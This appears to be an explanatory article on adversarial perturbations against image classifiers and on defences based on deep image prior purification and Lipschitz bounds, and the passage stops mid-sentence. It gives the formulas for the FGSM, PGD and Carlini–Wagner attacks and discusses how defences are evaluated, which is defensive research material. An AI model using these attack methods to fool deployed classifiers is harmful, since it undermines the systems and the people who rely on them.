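# Deep image prior and Lipschitz regularisation as defences against adversarial perturbations

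## Adversarial perturbations and how a defence is measured

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong answer. Most research on the subject concerns image classifiers, where the change can be too faint for a person to see. Two groups, one around Battista Biggio and one around Christian Szegedy, described the effect independently in 2013, and researchers have proposed defences ever since. One defence, deep image prior, rebuilds each image with an untrained neural network before the classifier receives it, in the hope of leaving the perturbation behind. Another, Lipschitz regularisation, limits the classifier's Lipschitz constant, which bounds how fast its output can change as its input changes. Judging either defence requires knowing what an attacker computes and how far to trust an accuracy figure measured under attack.

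### Scores, gradients and budgets

An image classifier turns pixel values into one score per class. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, has images of 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel. A network for CIFAR-10 therefore takes in 3,072 numbers, usually scaled to run from 0 to 1, and returns ten scores, called logits. The predicted class is the one with the highest logit. The softmax function converts the logits z into positive numbers that sum to 1 and are treated as probabilities: pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). The usual measure of error, the cross-entropy loss, is −log p for the correct class. It is near zero when the network gives the correct class almost all the probability, and grows as that probability shrinks.

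An attacker changes the image to increase the network's loss, leaving the weights fixed. Backpropagation, which computes the gradients used to adjust the weights and lower the loss during training, also gives the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, written ∇ₓL. This gradient has 3,072 entries, one for each pixel value, and each entry is the rate at which the loss changes as that value increases. The attacker increases pixel values with positive entries and decreases those with negative entries.

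Without some limit the attacker could paste in a different picture, so every test fixes a perturbation budget, ε. Two ways of measuring a perturbation δ dominate:

- the ℓ∞ norm, ‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ|, which is the largest change to any single pixel value;
- the ℓ2 norm, ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + … + δₙ²), which is the ordinary Euclidean length of the whole change.

On CIFAR-10, the usual perturbation budgets are 8/255 in ℓ∞ (eight of the 255 brightness steps) and 0.5 in ℓ2. Accuracies under the two budgets are not directly comparable, because changing all 3,072 values by 8/255 gives a perturbation with a Euclidean length of about 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 budget. Neither norm matches real threats well. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues acknowledge this in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), but argue that a model that fails under these simple limits will almost certainly fail under more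 realistic ones.

### Many tiny changes

The simplest attack spends the whole ℓ∞ budget in one step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, named it the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

Here x is the image and y is its correct label. The sign function keeps only the direction of each gradient entry, so every pixel value moves up or down by exactly ε.

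A linear score shows why this does so much damage. Let s(x) = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ. If each xᵢ moves by ε in the direction of the sign of its weight wᵢ, it adds ε|wᵢ| to the score, and the total change is ε·m·n, where m is the average of |wᵢ|. With n = 3,072, m = 0.01 and ε = 8/255, each pixel value contributes about 0.0003 on average, but together they contribute 0.96. An image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so with weights of the same size, the same invisible change to each value would move the score by 47. Random noise has a much smaller effect because its contributions mostly cancel. If all the weights have size 0.01, choosing each sign at random in the small image typically moves the score by about 0.017, some 55 times less than the attack does.

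Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks are close enough to linear for this arithmetic to carry over. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, FGSM with ε = 0.25 raised the error rate of one of their networks to 89.4%. The argument has not held up as a full explanation. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that networks are less linear along the FGSM direction than along a random one. However, Carlini and Wagner had earlier found, in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), that the logit of the attacker's chosen class rose almost linearly along the straight path from each of 1,000 test images to its adversarial version, with a correlation above 0.9. Both findings can be true, since the logit can change slope many times along a path and still rise steadily. The sum of tiny changes is probably best treated as a rough guide to the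 size of the effect.

### Stronger attacks

Real networks are nonlinear, so one large gradient step often fails, and projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small ones instead. It starts from a random point within the budget, moves each pixel value by a small step α in the direction of the gradient's sign, clips the result back into the budget, and repeats with a fresh gradient. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around single images and reached nearly the same loss each time. They took this as evidence that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better.

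PGD fixes the budget and maximises the loss. The ℓ2 attack of Carlini and Wagner fixes the outcome and looks for the shortest perturbation that achieves it, by minimising

‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ), with f(x′) = max( maxᵢ≠ₜ Z(x′)ᵢ − Z(x′)ₜ , −κ )

where Z stands for the logits and t for the class the attacker wants. With κ = 0 the term f falls to zero as soon as class t has the top score, and a larger κ demands a more confident mistake. A binary search finds the smallest constant c that still succeeds. The attack made its name on defensive distillation, a defence that trains a second network on the softened outputs of a first. Earlier attacks succeeded against it 0.5% of the time, and Carlini and Wagner's succeeded every time.

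PGD can also fail for numerical reasons. If a network is extremely confident, the softmax probability rounds to 1 and the cross-entropy gradient rounds to zero, so the attack has no gradient to follow towards errors that still exist nearby. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, showed this on a CIFAR-10 model with 81.3% accuracy on clean images. The model looked almost immune to a PGD variant using cross-entropy, which left its accuracy at 79.67%, but their full test reduced it to 40.22%.

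AutoAttack is now the standard test for defences. It runs four attacks and counts a defence as failing on an image if any of them succeeds. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their step size automatically, one using cross-entropy loss and the other a loss that does not change when the logits are rescaled. FAB searches for the smallest successful perturbation, and Square Attack uses random search without gradients. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models and measured lower accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one, with a gap of more than ten percentage points for 13 models.

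AutoAttack assumes a fixed network, so it may not reliably measure a purification defence that runs an optimisation on every incoming image. In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) tested nine such defences with attacks fitted to each and found the published accuracy too high for all nine. The accuracy of one defence fell from 69.71% to 33.7%.

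### What the attacker knows

Accuracy under attack means little without the threat model, which states the limits on what the attacker wants, can change and knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the full model, including its parameters, and can compute its gradients. A black-box attacker lacks the parameters but can train a substitute network and attack that instead, relying on the tendency of adversarial images to fool other networks as well. The attacker can also query the target and estimate gradients from the scores it returns. If the target returns only the final label, the attacker can search along the decision boundary, which takes many more queries.

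How much this changes the result is plain from a single CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues had trained to resist attack and then tested at ε = 8/255:

| Attack | Network used to compute it | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 87.3% |
| PGD, 7 steps | Same design, ordinary training | 86.0% |
| PGD, 7 steps | Independent copy with the same robust training | 64.2% |
| FGSM | The network itself | 56.1% |
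| PGD, 7 steps | The network itself | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | The network itself | 45.8% |

A tester who stopped at the second row would have credited the network with almost perfect resistance.

An attacker's knowledge of the defence is separate from their knowledge of the classifier. A defence-unaware attack targets the undefended classifier, while an adaptive attack targets the whole system and tries to defeat that particular defence. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) drew this distinction for detectors of adversarial images. It described a "zero-knowledge" adversary, a "perfect-knowledge" adversary, and an intermediate one who knows the detection scheme but not its trained parameters.

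The term "white-box" can mislead, because many papers use it for an attacker who knows every parameter of the classifier but does not know that a defence stands in front of it. *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses* (Athalye and Carlini, 2018) tests two defences that clean an image before classifying it, both published as white-box defences at a leading vision conference. When the attack accounted for the cleaning step, accuracy on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, fell to 0% for both defences, with a smaller perturbation budget than in the original papers. For one of the two, ordinary PGD run through the whole system was enough to produce this result.

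Carlini and colleagues see no justification for testing a defence against an attacker who is unaware of it, except that a defence which fails even this test is useless. They appeal to Kerckhoffs' principle, the rule in cryptography that a system must stay secure when everything but its key is public. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen published defences, nearly all of which had already withstood adaptive attacks run by their own designers. Those attacks were often taken from earlier work and had not been adapted to the new defence. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, so AutoAttack is only a minimum test.

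### Upper and lower bounds

Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a classifier gets right and would still get right under every perturbation within the budget. No one can test every perturbation. A successful attack proves that an image is not robust, but a failed attack does not prove that it is, because a better attack might succeed. The accuracy measured under an attack is therefore an upper bound on robust accuracy, and stronger attacks can only lower that bound.

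A certificate is a mathematical proof that no perturbation up to a stated size can change the classifier's decision on a given image. A known Lipschitz constant is one way to obtain it. Certified accuracy counts the images that the classifier gets right and for which such a proof covers the perturbation budget. Images without a proof may still be safe, so this count is a lower bound on the number of images that the classifier gets right under every perturbation within the budget. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) caution in *Lipschitz Thinking* that a certificate shows that a decision is stable, not that it is correct, so a classifier can also be certified on an image that it confidently misclassifies.

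Occasionally the verified lower bound and the upper bound from an attack nearly meet. Croce and Hein tested an MNIST network with a verified robust accuracy of 93.32% at ε = 0.3 and measured 93.96% under AutoAttack, so the true figure on those images lies within that 0.64-point range. The network's designers had reported 96.38% from their own attack, a valid but loose upper bound. Most defences have no lower bound, so their published robust accuracy depends heavily on how hard the evaluators tried to break them.

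### Adversarial training as the comparison

The defence that has best survived this kind of testing is adversarial training, in which the network learns from perturbed images made afresh as training goes on. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a problem with two layers:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximum is the attack, for which Mądry and colleagues used PGD. The outer minimum is ordinary training of the weights θ on the attacked images, with the loss averaged (E) over the training set. Because PGD only approximates the worst case, the method carries no guarantee, and its measured accuracy under attack is still only an upper bound on its true robust accuracy. AutoAttack later reduced the accuracy of their CIFAR-10 model to 44.04%, three percentage points below the reported figure.

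Adversarially trained models have become more robust since then, but they lose accuracy on clean images. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared 186 of them with ordinary models. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in the ℓ∞ category classifies 93.6% of clean images correctly and 75.28% under AutoAttack at 8/255. The best ordinary model reaches 99.5% on clean images. Bunzel could match 96 models in that category to an ordinary network of the same or similar design, and their clean accuracy was on average 7.59 percentage points lower. Perfect robust accuracy may not be a sensible target at this perturbation size, because people also misread some of the images. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) showed people the perturbed images that its own model, with 73.71% robust accuracy, got wrong, and they misread many of them too.

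## How an untrained network favours natural images

A defence built on deep image prior changes the image before it reaches the classifier, rather than changing the classifier as adversarial training does. It uses a second network with random weights and no training data. The method comes from image restoration, where a "prior" is an assumption about what images usually look like. Restoration needs a prior because many different clean images could have produced the same damaged one. Most priors are either hand-written formulas or networks trained on large collections of photographs. Ulyanov, Vedaldi and Lempitsky showed in *Deep Image Prior* (2018) that the structure of a convolutional network can serve as a prior before any training.

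### Fitting one image

A convolutional network computes each value in a layer from a small neighbourhood in the layer before, and applies the same small filters at every position. The network in *Deep Image Prior* outputs an image. It has an hourglass shape: the first layers shrink their input to coarser and coarser grids, and the later ones enlarge it again to full size. It has about two million weights, written θ. To restore a corrupted image x, the procedure runs as follows:

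1. Fill an input array z with random numbers, 32 for each pixel position, and keep it fixed from then on.
2. Set the weights θ to random values.
3. Compute the output image f_θ(z) and its squared distance from the corrupted image, ‖f_θ(z) − x‖².
4. Adjust the weights slightly to reduce that distance, and return to step 3.
5. Stop after a limited number of rounds and keep the current output as the restored image.

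The corrupted image serves only as the target for the network's output, not as its input, and the network starts from new random weights for each image. The procedure uses no information from other photographs, so any preference for the clean image over the corruption must come from the network's structure and the way gradient descent adjusts its weights.

The distance in step 3 reaches zero only when the network reproduces x exactly, including its corruption, which is why step 5 matters. Ulyanov and colleagues fitted a network to a cartoon that JPEG compression had made blocky. After 2,400 rounds the output showed most of the picture without the blocks, but by 50,000 rounds the blocks had returned.

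They then compared how fast the network fits four targets: a natural image, the same image with noise added, the same image with its pixels shuffled, and pure noise. The error fell quickly for the first two and much more slowly for the other two. Shuffling changes the pixels' positions but not their values, so the slower fit to the shuffled image must come from the loss of spatial order. In their words, the network "offers high impedance to noise and low impedance to signal". Scarlett, Heckel and colleagues (2022) report in *Theoretical Perspectives on Deep Learning Methods in Inverse Problems* that a simpler untrained network, the deep decoder, fitted a clean picture in about 300 rounds and noise in about 3,000.

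The gap is large enough to be useful for removing noise. Ulyanov and colleagues tested nine standard colour photographs with random noise of standard deviation 25 on the 255-step brightness scale. After 1,800 rounds, the network's output reached a peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) of 29.22 decibels. PSNR measures closeness to the clean image on a logarithmic scale, and 29.22 decibels means a typical error of about 9 brightness steps. Averaging over late rounds and over two runs raised the PSNR to 31.00, compared with 31.42 for CBM3D, a leading hand-designed method.

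### The linear case

A linear model is enough to produce the effect, and its arithmetic is easy to follow. Suppose the output is Jθ, where J is a fixed matrix and all the weights start at zero. Any such matrix comes with a set of perpendicular patterns w₁, w₂, …, wₙ (its left singular vectors), each with a strength σᵢ. Every image is a sum of these patterns in some proportion. With step size η and the loss ½‖x − Jθ‖², one round of gradient descent gives

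θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + ηJᵀ(x − Jθₜ)

Multiplying by J and subtracting from x shows what happens to the part of the image that the model has not yet fitted:

x − Jθₜ₊₁ = (I − ηJJᵀ)(x − Jθₜ)

Along pattern wᵢ, each round multiplies the unfitted part by 1 − ησᵢ². Writing rᵢ for the rate ησᵢ², the model has fitted the fraction 1 − (1 − rᵢ)ᵗ of that component after t rounds. Two components whose rates differ by a factor of 100 separate like this:

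| Rounds | Fitted at r = 0.05 | Fitted at r = 0.0005 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40.1% | 0.5% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 4.9% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 39.4% |
| 5,000 | over 99.9% | 91.8% |

If the clean image lies in the fast component and the corruption in the slow one, stopping at round 100 reproduces almost all of the image and about a twentieth of the corruption. By round 5,000, the output contains most of the corruption.

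The formula does not include a component's size, so the network reproduces a faint pattern with a high rate as completely as a strong one. Whether *Deep image prior* can remove a perturbation therefore depends on the perturbation's pattern, not its size. Size does affect the best moment to stop. In this example, the total squared error is lowest near round 77 if the image component is as large as the corruption, but near round 118 if the image component is ten times larger, because even a small unfitted fraction of a large component adds a lot of error.

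### Why smooth patterns come first

*Denoising and Regularization via Exploiting the Structural Bias of Convolutional Generators* (Heckel and Soltanolkotabi, 2019) identifies which patterns have the high rates in a small two-layer network, G(C) = ReLU(UC)v. C holds the adjustable weights, v is a fixed vector, ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and U applies a fixed smoothing filter. The output is not linear in C, but if the network has enough channels (parallel grids of values within a layer), it behaves almost like a linear model near its random starting point. The matrix of derivatives of the output with respect to the weights then takes the place of J.

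Heckel and Soltanolkotabi proved that the patterns of this matrix are close to sine and cosine waves and that the strengths depend only on the filter in U. With common smoothing filters, the strengths fall steeply from low-frequency waves, which vary slowly across the image, to high-frequency waves, which vary from pixel to pixel. Photographs have most of their energy (squared length) at low frequencies, while random noise spreads its energy evenly across all frequencies. The network therefore fits most of a photograph before most of the noise.

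Their theorem quantifies this for a signal built from the p lowest of n frequencies, with Gaussian noise added. If the rates drop sharply after the p-th frequency, stopping at a suitable time leaves at most about 2p/n of the noise energy in the output. For a signal that uses a tenth of the frequencies, that is about a fifth of the noise energy. No method could do better by more than a constant factor.

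The proof requires the number of channels to be at least a constant times n/ε⁸, where ε is the tolerated relative error. With ε = 0.1, that is the constant times 100 million n, whereas the usual deep image prior network has 128 channels per layer. Scarlett and colleagues add that untrained networks in practice do not normally behave like a linear model, and that the linear analysis cannot explain why these networks outperform linear models.

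Still, the predicted order seems to hold in networks of ordinary size. Heckel and Soltanolkotabi tracked a four-layer deep decoder with 64 channels and found that the patterns it fitted fastest stayed close to low-frequency waves through 3,500 rounds. In *Understanding Untrained Deep Models for Inverse Problems*, Alkhouri, Bell and colleagues (2025) denoised a one-dimensional square wave with a three-layer convolutional network and compared the result with that of the linear formula. The two curves of quality against time were nearly identical.

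Direct measurements on images support this. Shi, Mettes and colleagues (2021), in *On Measuring and Controlling the Spectral Bias of the Deep Image Prior*, split the frequencies of an image into five bands and tracked how closely the output matched the target in each. The lowest band matched first, followed by the higher ones. Restoration quality peaked when the lowest band matched almost perfectly and the highest was still far from matching, then fell as the match in the higher bands improved.

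Researchers call this ordering spectral bias, and it also occurs outside image restoration. *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (2018) describes it in ordinary networks, which learned low frequencies first even when the high ones had larger amplitudes. Small random changes to the weights also destroyed high frequencies in the learned function sooner than low ones, which suggests that producing high frequencies takes finely tuned weights. A recent review, *Spectral methods* (2026), traces the bias to the eigenvalues of the neural tangent kernel, JJᵀ, but treats this as an explanation for only some architectures.

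### Which part of the network matters

The choice of network can weaken or remove the ordering. In *The Spectral Bias of the Deep Image Prior*, Chakrabarty and Maji (2019) fitted a signal made of two sine waves, with 5 and 50 cycles. A convolutional network matched the slow wave after 45 rounds and the fast one after 151. When they replaced the convolutions with fully connected layers, in which every value depends on every value in the layer before, the network learned both waves at the same speed. On photographs, the peak PSNR during a run averaged 27.47 decibels with convolutions and at most 20.54 with fully connected layers in their place. Another kind of fully connected network, which computes each pixel's brightness from its coordinates and learns low frequencies first, reached 27.58. Denoising therefore seems to depend on learning low frequencies first, which a network can do without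 convolutions.

Heckel and Soltanolkotabi attribute the effect more to the fixed smoothing filters. Most generators contain these filters incidentally, because the standard way of enlarging a grid also smooths it. With fixed filters, the network needed more than ten times as many rounds to fit noise as to fit a synthetic MRI picture. With only trainable filters the gap was small, and it nearly vanished once the network had many more weights than pixels. Chakrabarty and Maji saw something similar when they widened their one-dimensional network to 1,280 channels and it generally learned the fast wave first. Shi and colleagues removed the enlarging layers and found that the network still learned low frequencies first, though by a smaller margin and with a lower peak in quality. The fixed filters are probably not strictly necessary, but they seem to be the most dependable source of the effect.

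Shi and colleagues also controlled the bias with a Lipschitz bound, which is the tool behind the other defence. They capped the Lipschitz constant of each convolutional layer in the image-generating network at a value λ. With λ = 1 the network could not reproduce the image's main structure, and with λ = 3 the output still picked up noise eventually. With λ = 2 quality rose and then stayed level, because the network could no longer fit much of the high-frequency noise. This cap limits the images the generator can produce, but it does not guarantee anything about the classifier that receives them.

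### Smooth is not the same as natural

Spectral bias favours natural images only to the extent that natural images are smooth and their corruption is not. Chakrabarty and Maji tested a case where neither condition holds by adding smooth, low-frequency noise to two finely detailed pictures, one of a woman in striped clothing and one of a baboon's face. The output contained the noise but not the fine detail after 20 rounds, and both after 500. The network never produced the clean picture, so no stopping rule could have found it.

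The network can also fail in the opposite way, by fitting a regular image as slowly as noise. When Heckel and Soltanolkotabi fitted a checkerboard of alternating black and white pixels, the error fell no faster than it did for random values. The checkerboard is highly regular, but all its variation is at the highest frequency. Shi and colleagues argue that detail which repeats across an image is quicker to fit than random noise of similar frequency, so the method does better on photographs than it would if it simply blurred them, though it still fits textures such as fur, fabric and foliage late in the process.

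### Is this a projection?

Ulyanov and colleagues describe early stopping as a projection onto the set of images that the network can produce with weights not too far from their random starting values. This is a much looser sense of "projection" than the one used in a different family of methods.

Those methods use a trained generator, which turns a short list of k numbers into an image of n values. For handwritten digits, Scarlett and colleagues suggest a k in the tens and n = 784. The weights stay fixed after training, and the user searches over the k inputs for the output nearest to a given image. The possible outputs form a thin surface in the space of images, and an ideal search returns the nearest point on it. This removes any corruption that leads away from the surface, however long the search runs, but it also removes real features that the generator cannot produce.

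Deep image prior keeps the network's input fixed and varies its weights. A colour photograph of 512 × 512 pixels has 786,432 values, and a network with two million weights can reproduce practically any such image, including its noise. The image in the network's range nearest to a corrupted image is therefore the corrupted image, so the restriction on the output comes from when the optimisation stops. In the 2020 journal version of *Deep Image Prior*, Ulyanov and colleagues draw the optimisation as a path that starts at a random image, often passes close to the clean one, and ends at the corrupted one.

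Projecting an image twice gives the same result as projecting it once, because the image already lies in the set after the first projection. With early stopping, a second run changes the image further. In the linear example, one run of 100 rounds keeps 4.9% of the slow component, and a second run on the result keeps 4.9% of that, or 0.24% of the original. Early stopping acts as a filter that reduces each component by a different amount.

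Some evidence supports Ulyanov and colleagues' description. Heckel and Soltanolkotabi found that the weights moved only slightly from their starting values to fit the MRI picture and much further to fit noise. But the set of reachable images has no fixed boundary, since it grows with every round and depends on the step size, the architecture and the random start.

A small enough untrained network has a restricted range. If a deep decoder has fewer weights, p, than the image has values, n, it cannot reproduce noise well at any stopping time. Scarlett and colleagues state a bound under which it captures at most roughly a fraction p/n of the noise energy, up to a logarithmic factor. On 100 photographs with the same noise in each colour channel, Heckel and Soltanolkotabi found that a small decoder reached 27.84 decibels without early stopping, while a large one reached 28.08 with it. The small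 decoder may still be a good choice because it avoids the need to choose a stopping time.

In some other tasks, large untrained networks can be fitted without early stopping. Heckel and Soltanolkotabi (2020), in *Compressive sensing with un-trained neural networks*, recovered images this way from a limited number of noise-free measurements, where the network's bias only had to fill in what was missing. In purification, the target is a complete image that already contains the perturbation, so a large network that fits the target perfectly also reproduces the perturbation in the image passed to the classifier.

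### Four premises of the defence

To defend against an attack, the method takes the adversarial image as the target x and gives the classifier the output of an early round. This reliably restores the correct label only if four premises hold.

1. *The network fits natural structure first.* The evidence for this is good for shapes and shading and weaker for fine texture. A classifier that relies on texture may lose information it needs at the same stopping time that removes a perturbation.

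2. *The network fits adversarial perturbations late.* Most of the evidence so far concerns random noise, which has equal energy at all frequencies. An attacker computes a perturbation from the classifier's gradient, so it has a structure of its own, related to both the classifier and the image. Whatever part of it varies smoothly will come back along with the picture. Theory about random noise cannot settle how large that part is, and researchers have to measure it for particular attacks.

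3. *The defender can find a good stopping point without the true label.* An experimenter can look through all the rounds and pick one where the classifier is right, but a working system has no label to check against. A single fixed number of rounds is a crude substitute. Alkhouri and colleagues denoised four photographs of cats from identical starting weights, and each reached its best quality at a different round. Automatic rules exist, but Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *A Principled Self-Referenced Early Stopping Approach for Deep Image Prior*, found that a leading one, which watches how much the output fluctuates, often stops too soon. Their own rules compare the output with a second reference made from the same noisy image, for instance another colour channel, and work best when the two do not share the same noise. An attacker is under no obligation to perturb the colour channels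 independently. These rules also aim for the round closest to the clean image, which need not be the round that the classifier handles best.

4. *The attacker did not design the perturbation against this procedure.* The order in which a network fits patterns follows largely from its architecture, which an attacker may know. Chakrabarty and Maji needed only smooth noise to defeat the restoration, although they were not trying to fool a classifier at the same time. An adaptive attacker would have to find a pattern that does both within the perturbation budget. A defence-unaware attack satisfies this premise automatically, so surviving one gives no information about whether such patterns exist.

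## Purifying inputs with a deep image prior

Between 2017 and 2022, several groups built defences on deep image prior. These defences all fit an untrained network to the incoming image, take an early output and pass it to an unchanged classifier. They differ mainly in how they decide when to stop fitting. Unless noted otherwise, the accuracies below come from defence-unaware attacks, in which the researchers computed the perturbation against the classifier alone before adding the purifier. These accuracies are therefore upper bounds on robust accuracy, and probably loose ones.

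Deciding when to stop is already a problem in image restoration. Wang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Early Stopping for Deep Image Prior*, complained that most earlier papers reported the peak quality of a run, measured against the clean original, but gave no way to find that peak without the original. A defender does not have the original either, and does not know whether anyone has attacked the image or how strongly.

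### A fixed number of rounds

The simplest way to decide when to stop fitting the network is to fix the number of rounds in advance. *The Robust Manifold Defense* (Ilyas, Jalal and colleagues, 2017) did this in an extension of Invert-and-Classify, a defence that searches a trained generator for the output nearest to the incoming image and classifies that output instead. Good generators for ImageNet were hard to train at the time, so the extension fitted an untrained network to each incoming ImageNet image and classified the network's output after a set number of rounds.

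Ilyas and colleagues tested this on 1,000 random ImageNet validation images with the ResNet-152 classifier. They attacked the classifier without the defence, using 20 steps of the basic iterative method (BIM), which is essentially PGD without the random start. Their pixel values ran from −1 to 1, twice the usual range, so a budget of 0.01 is about 1.3 of the 255 brightness steps.

| Budget on [−1, 1] | Budget on the usual scale | Most rounds allowed | Clean images: bare / purified | Attacked images: bare / purified |
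|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.3/255 | 500 | 71% / 52% | 5% / 49% |
| 0.05 | 6.4/255 | 500 | 71% / 52% | 2% / 40% |
| 0.10 | 12.8/255 | 100 | 71% / 35% | 1% / 30% |

Purification restored the correct label for most of the images that the attack had caused the classifier to get wrong, but it also caused errors on many clean images. At the smallest attack budget, accuracy on purified attacked images was within three percentage points of accuracy on purified clean images, so the reconstruction itself accounts for most of the drop in accuracy from the bare classifier's 71% to 49%.

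The change from 500 rounds to 100 is a more serious weakness. Ilyas and colleagues shortened the run for the largest budget because a longer one rebuilt the perturbation, and the output fooled the classifier again. The table therefore in effect describes two defences, each matched to an attack strength known beforehand. A real defender has to choose between 100 rounds, with 35% accuracy on clean images, and 500 rounds, which lose the protection against the strongest attack.

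They also stopped a run early if the mean squared error between the output and the incoming image fell below 0.005. This rule could not replace the cap on rounds, because the fixed threshold does not adapt to the attack budget ε. Each step of their attack was twice the budget before clipping, so almost every pixel value ended exactly ε away from its original. The mean squared error between a clean image and its attacked version is then about ε², which is 0.0001, 0.0025 and 0.01 for the three budgets. With the two smaller budgets, the run stops while the output is still further from the attacked image than the clean image is. With the largest, even a perfect copy of the clean image would have an error of 0.01, so the network has to reproduce at least 29% of the perturbation's amplitude to get down to 0.005.

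In *Exploring Properties of the Deep Image Prior*, Kattamis, Adel and Weller (2019) attacked 20 images with three methods at four strengths, fitted a network to each attacked image, and classified the output every 100 rounds with ResNet-18, a smaller classifier. The classifier's confidence in the correct class rose early, then fell as the output converged on the attacked image. The round at which confidence peaked varied with the kind and strength of attack. Confidence could also peak before the picture looked finished. In their example of a knife, it passed 0.5 after 200 rounds, though the output was still very blurry at 300 or 400.

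To test the defence, they stopped the optimisation at fixed iteration counts and used 500 images that ResNet-18 had classified correctly, so accuracy on the unattacked images was 100% before purification.

| Attack (budget in brightness steps) | No purifier | 500 rounds | 750 rounds | 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 67.5% | 75.3% | 79.6% |
| FGSM (2) | 21.7% | 66.2% | 73.1% | 75.1% |
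| FGSM (5) | 3.5% | 61.2% | 69.0% | 70.1% |
| FGSM (10) | 2.6% | 58.4% | 62.9% | 59.9% |
| BIM (10) | 0.2% | 61.8% | 66.2% | 69.2% |
| Least-likely class (10) | 1.1% | 64.2% | 73.5% | 78.5% |

The least-likely-class attack is a version of BIM that pushes the image towards the class to which the classifier assigns the lowest probability. After 1,000 rounds, the classifier was almost as accurate on these images as on clean ones. For FGSM images at the same budget, accuracy was higher at 750 rounds than at 1,000. Clean accuracy was still rising at 1,000 rounds, but Kattamis and colleagues stopped there because longer runs would have made the defence too slow to be practical. Most changes they made to the network's design had little effect, but the method failed when the network was very shallow or had no skip connections, which carry detail directly from early layers to late ones.

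### Stopping where the fit slows down

In 2020 Tao Dai and colleagues introduced DIPDefend, which became the standard comparison for later work. It chooses a stopping point for each image. Because the network fits smooth content first, the PSNR between the output and the incoming image climbs steeply and then levels off. DIPDefend stops near where the curve levels off. The group's 2022 journal article, *Deep image prior based defense against adversarial examples*, describes the network as first learning mainly features that resist the perturbation, then those sensitive to it.

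The PSNR curve is noisy and has no clear peak, so DIPDefend smooths it. *Performance Improvement of Image-Reconstruction-Based Defense against Adversarial Attack* (2022) gives the formulas. With pₜ for the PSNR at round t, sₜ for the smoothed value and bₜ for its estimated trend:

sₜ = α·pₜ + (1 − α)(sₜ₋₁ + bₜ₋₁)

bₜ = β(sₜ − sₜ₋₁) + (1 − β)bₜ₋₁

The run ends when sₜ first drops below sₜ₋₁. This can happen while the PSNR is still rising slowly, because the trend term builds up during the steep climb and carries the smoothed curve above the PSNR curve when the climb slows. The smoothed curve then falls back, which creates the peak.

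Because the smoothing creates the peak, its position depends heavily on the constants α and β. If the PSNR jumped to its final level at once and stayed there, the formulas would put the peak at about round 240 with both constants at 0.01, and at about round 2,400 with both at 0.001, whatever the final level was. Real curves rise more gradually, and their shape shifts the stopping point somewhat. But Dai and colleagues chose the constants by experiment and used the same values for every image, so the stopping point is still in good part fixed in advance.

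*Performance Improvement of Image-Reconstruction-Based Defense against Adversarial Attack* supports this with tests on 500 ImageNet images, using ResNet-50 and FGSM. Smaller constants gave longer runs and higher accuracy, up to 65.4% at a perturbation budget of 2/255 with 224 seconds of computing. But the smallest constants were not the best for every image, and choosing among four settings for each image in hindsight gave higher accuracy than using any one setting for all of them.

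The same paper proposed a shortcut that needs no hindsight. It blurs the image with increasingly large filters, from 3 to 13 pixels wide, and guesses that the true class is the first label that differs from the original, or the original label if none differs. It then runs DIPDefend with the fastest constants, and moves on to slower ones only if the output's label disagrees with the guess. At the same budget, this gave 62.6% accuracy in 143 seconds. Blurring is a rather crude way to guess the label, but this method, unlike DIPDefend, uses the classifier to help decide when to stop.

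### Two networks in a row

Shi, Fan and colleagues (2020), in *Unsupervised Adversarial Defense through Tandem Deep Image Priors*, instead used two untrained networks. The first captures the main content of the attacked image, and the second recovers a clean version from the first network's output. The second network is meant to restore some of the image quality lost by stopping the fitting early, without using the attacked image again.

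Accuracy on clean images still fell by 17 to 20 percentage points across four classifiers. With Inception-v3, it fell from 86.4% to 67.2%. After purification, Inception-v3 correctly classified 67.3% of FGSM images and 65.2% of Carlini–Wagner images, so those attacks had little further effect. It correctly classified only 47.2% of BIM images, and DenseNet-161 only 24.6%.

Shi, Fan and colleagues also tested HGD, a denoiser trained in advance on attacked images. With HGD, Inception-v3 was 81.7% accurate on clean images but only 0.8% accurate under BIM. The untrained networks reduced accuracy on clean images much more, but accuracy then fell less under attack, at least when the attack was not designed to account for them.

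### Following the classifier's decisions

Ding, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Delving into Deep Image Prior for Adversarial Defense*, argued that a rule based on pixels alone misses the change in the classifier's answer, which is what matters. The problem is worst for attacks such as Carlini–Wagner, which look for the smallest perturbation that works and so leave the image just across the decision boundary. The PSNR curve is smooth there, so its bend can easily come after the output has returned to the wrong class.

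Their method runs the reconstruction well past any sensible stopping point and uses the classifier's labels to work backwards:

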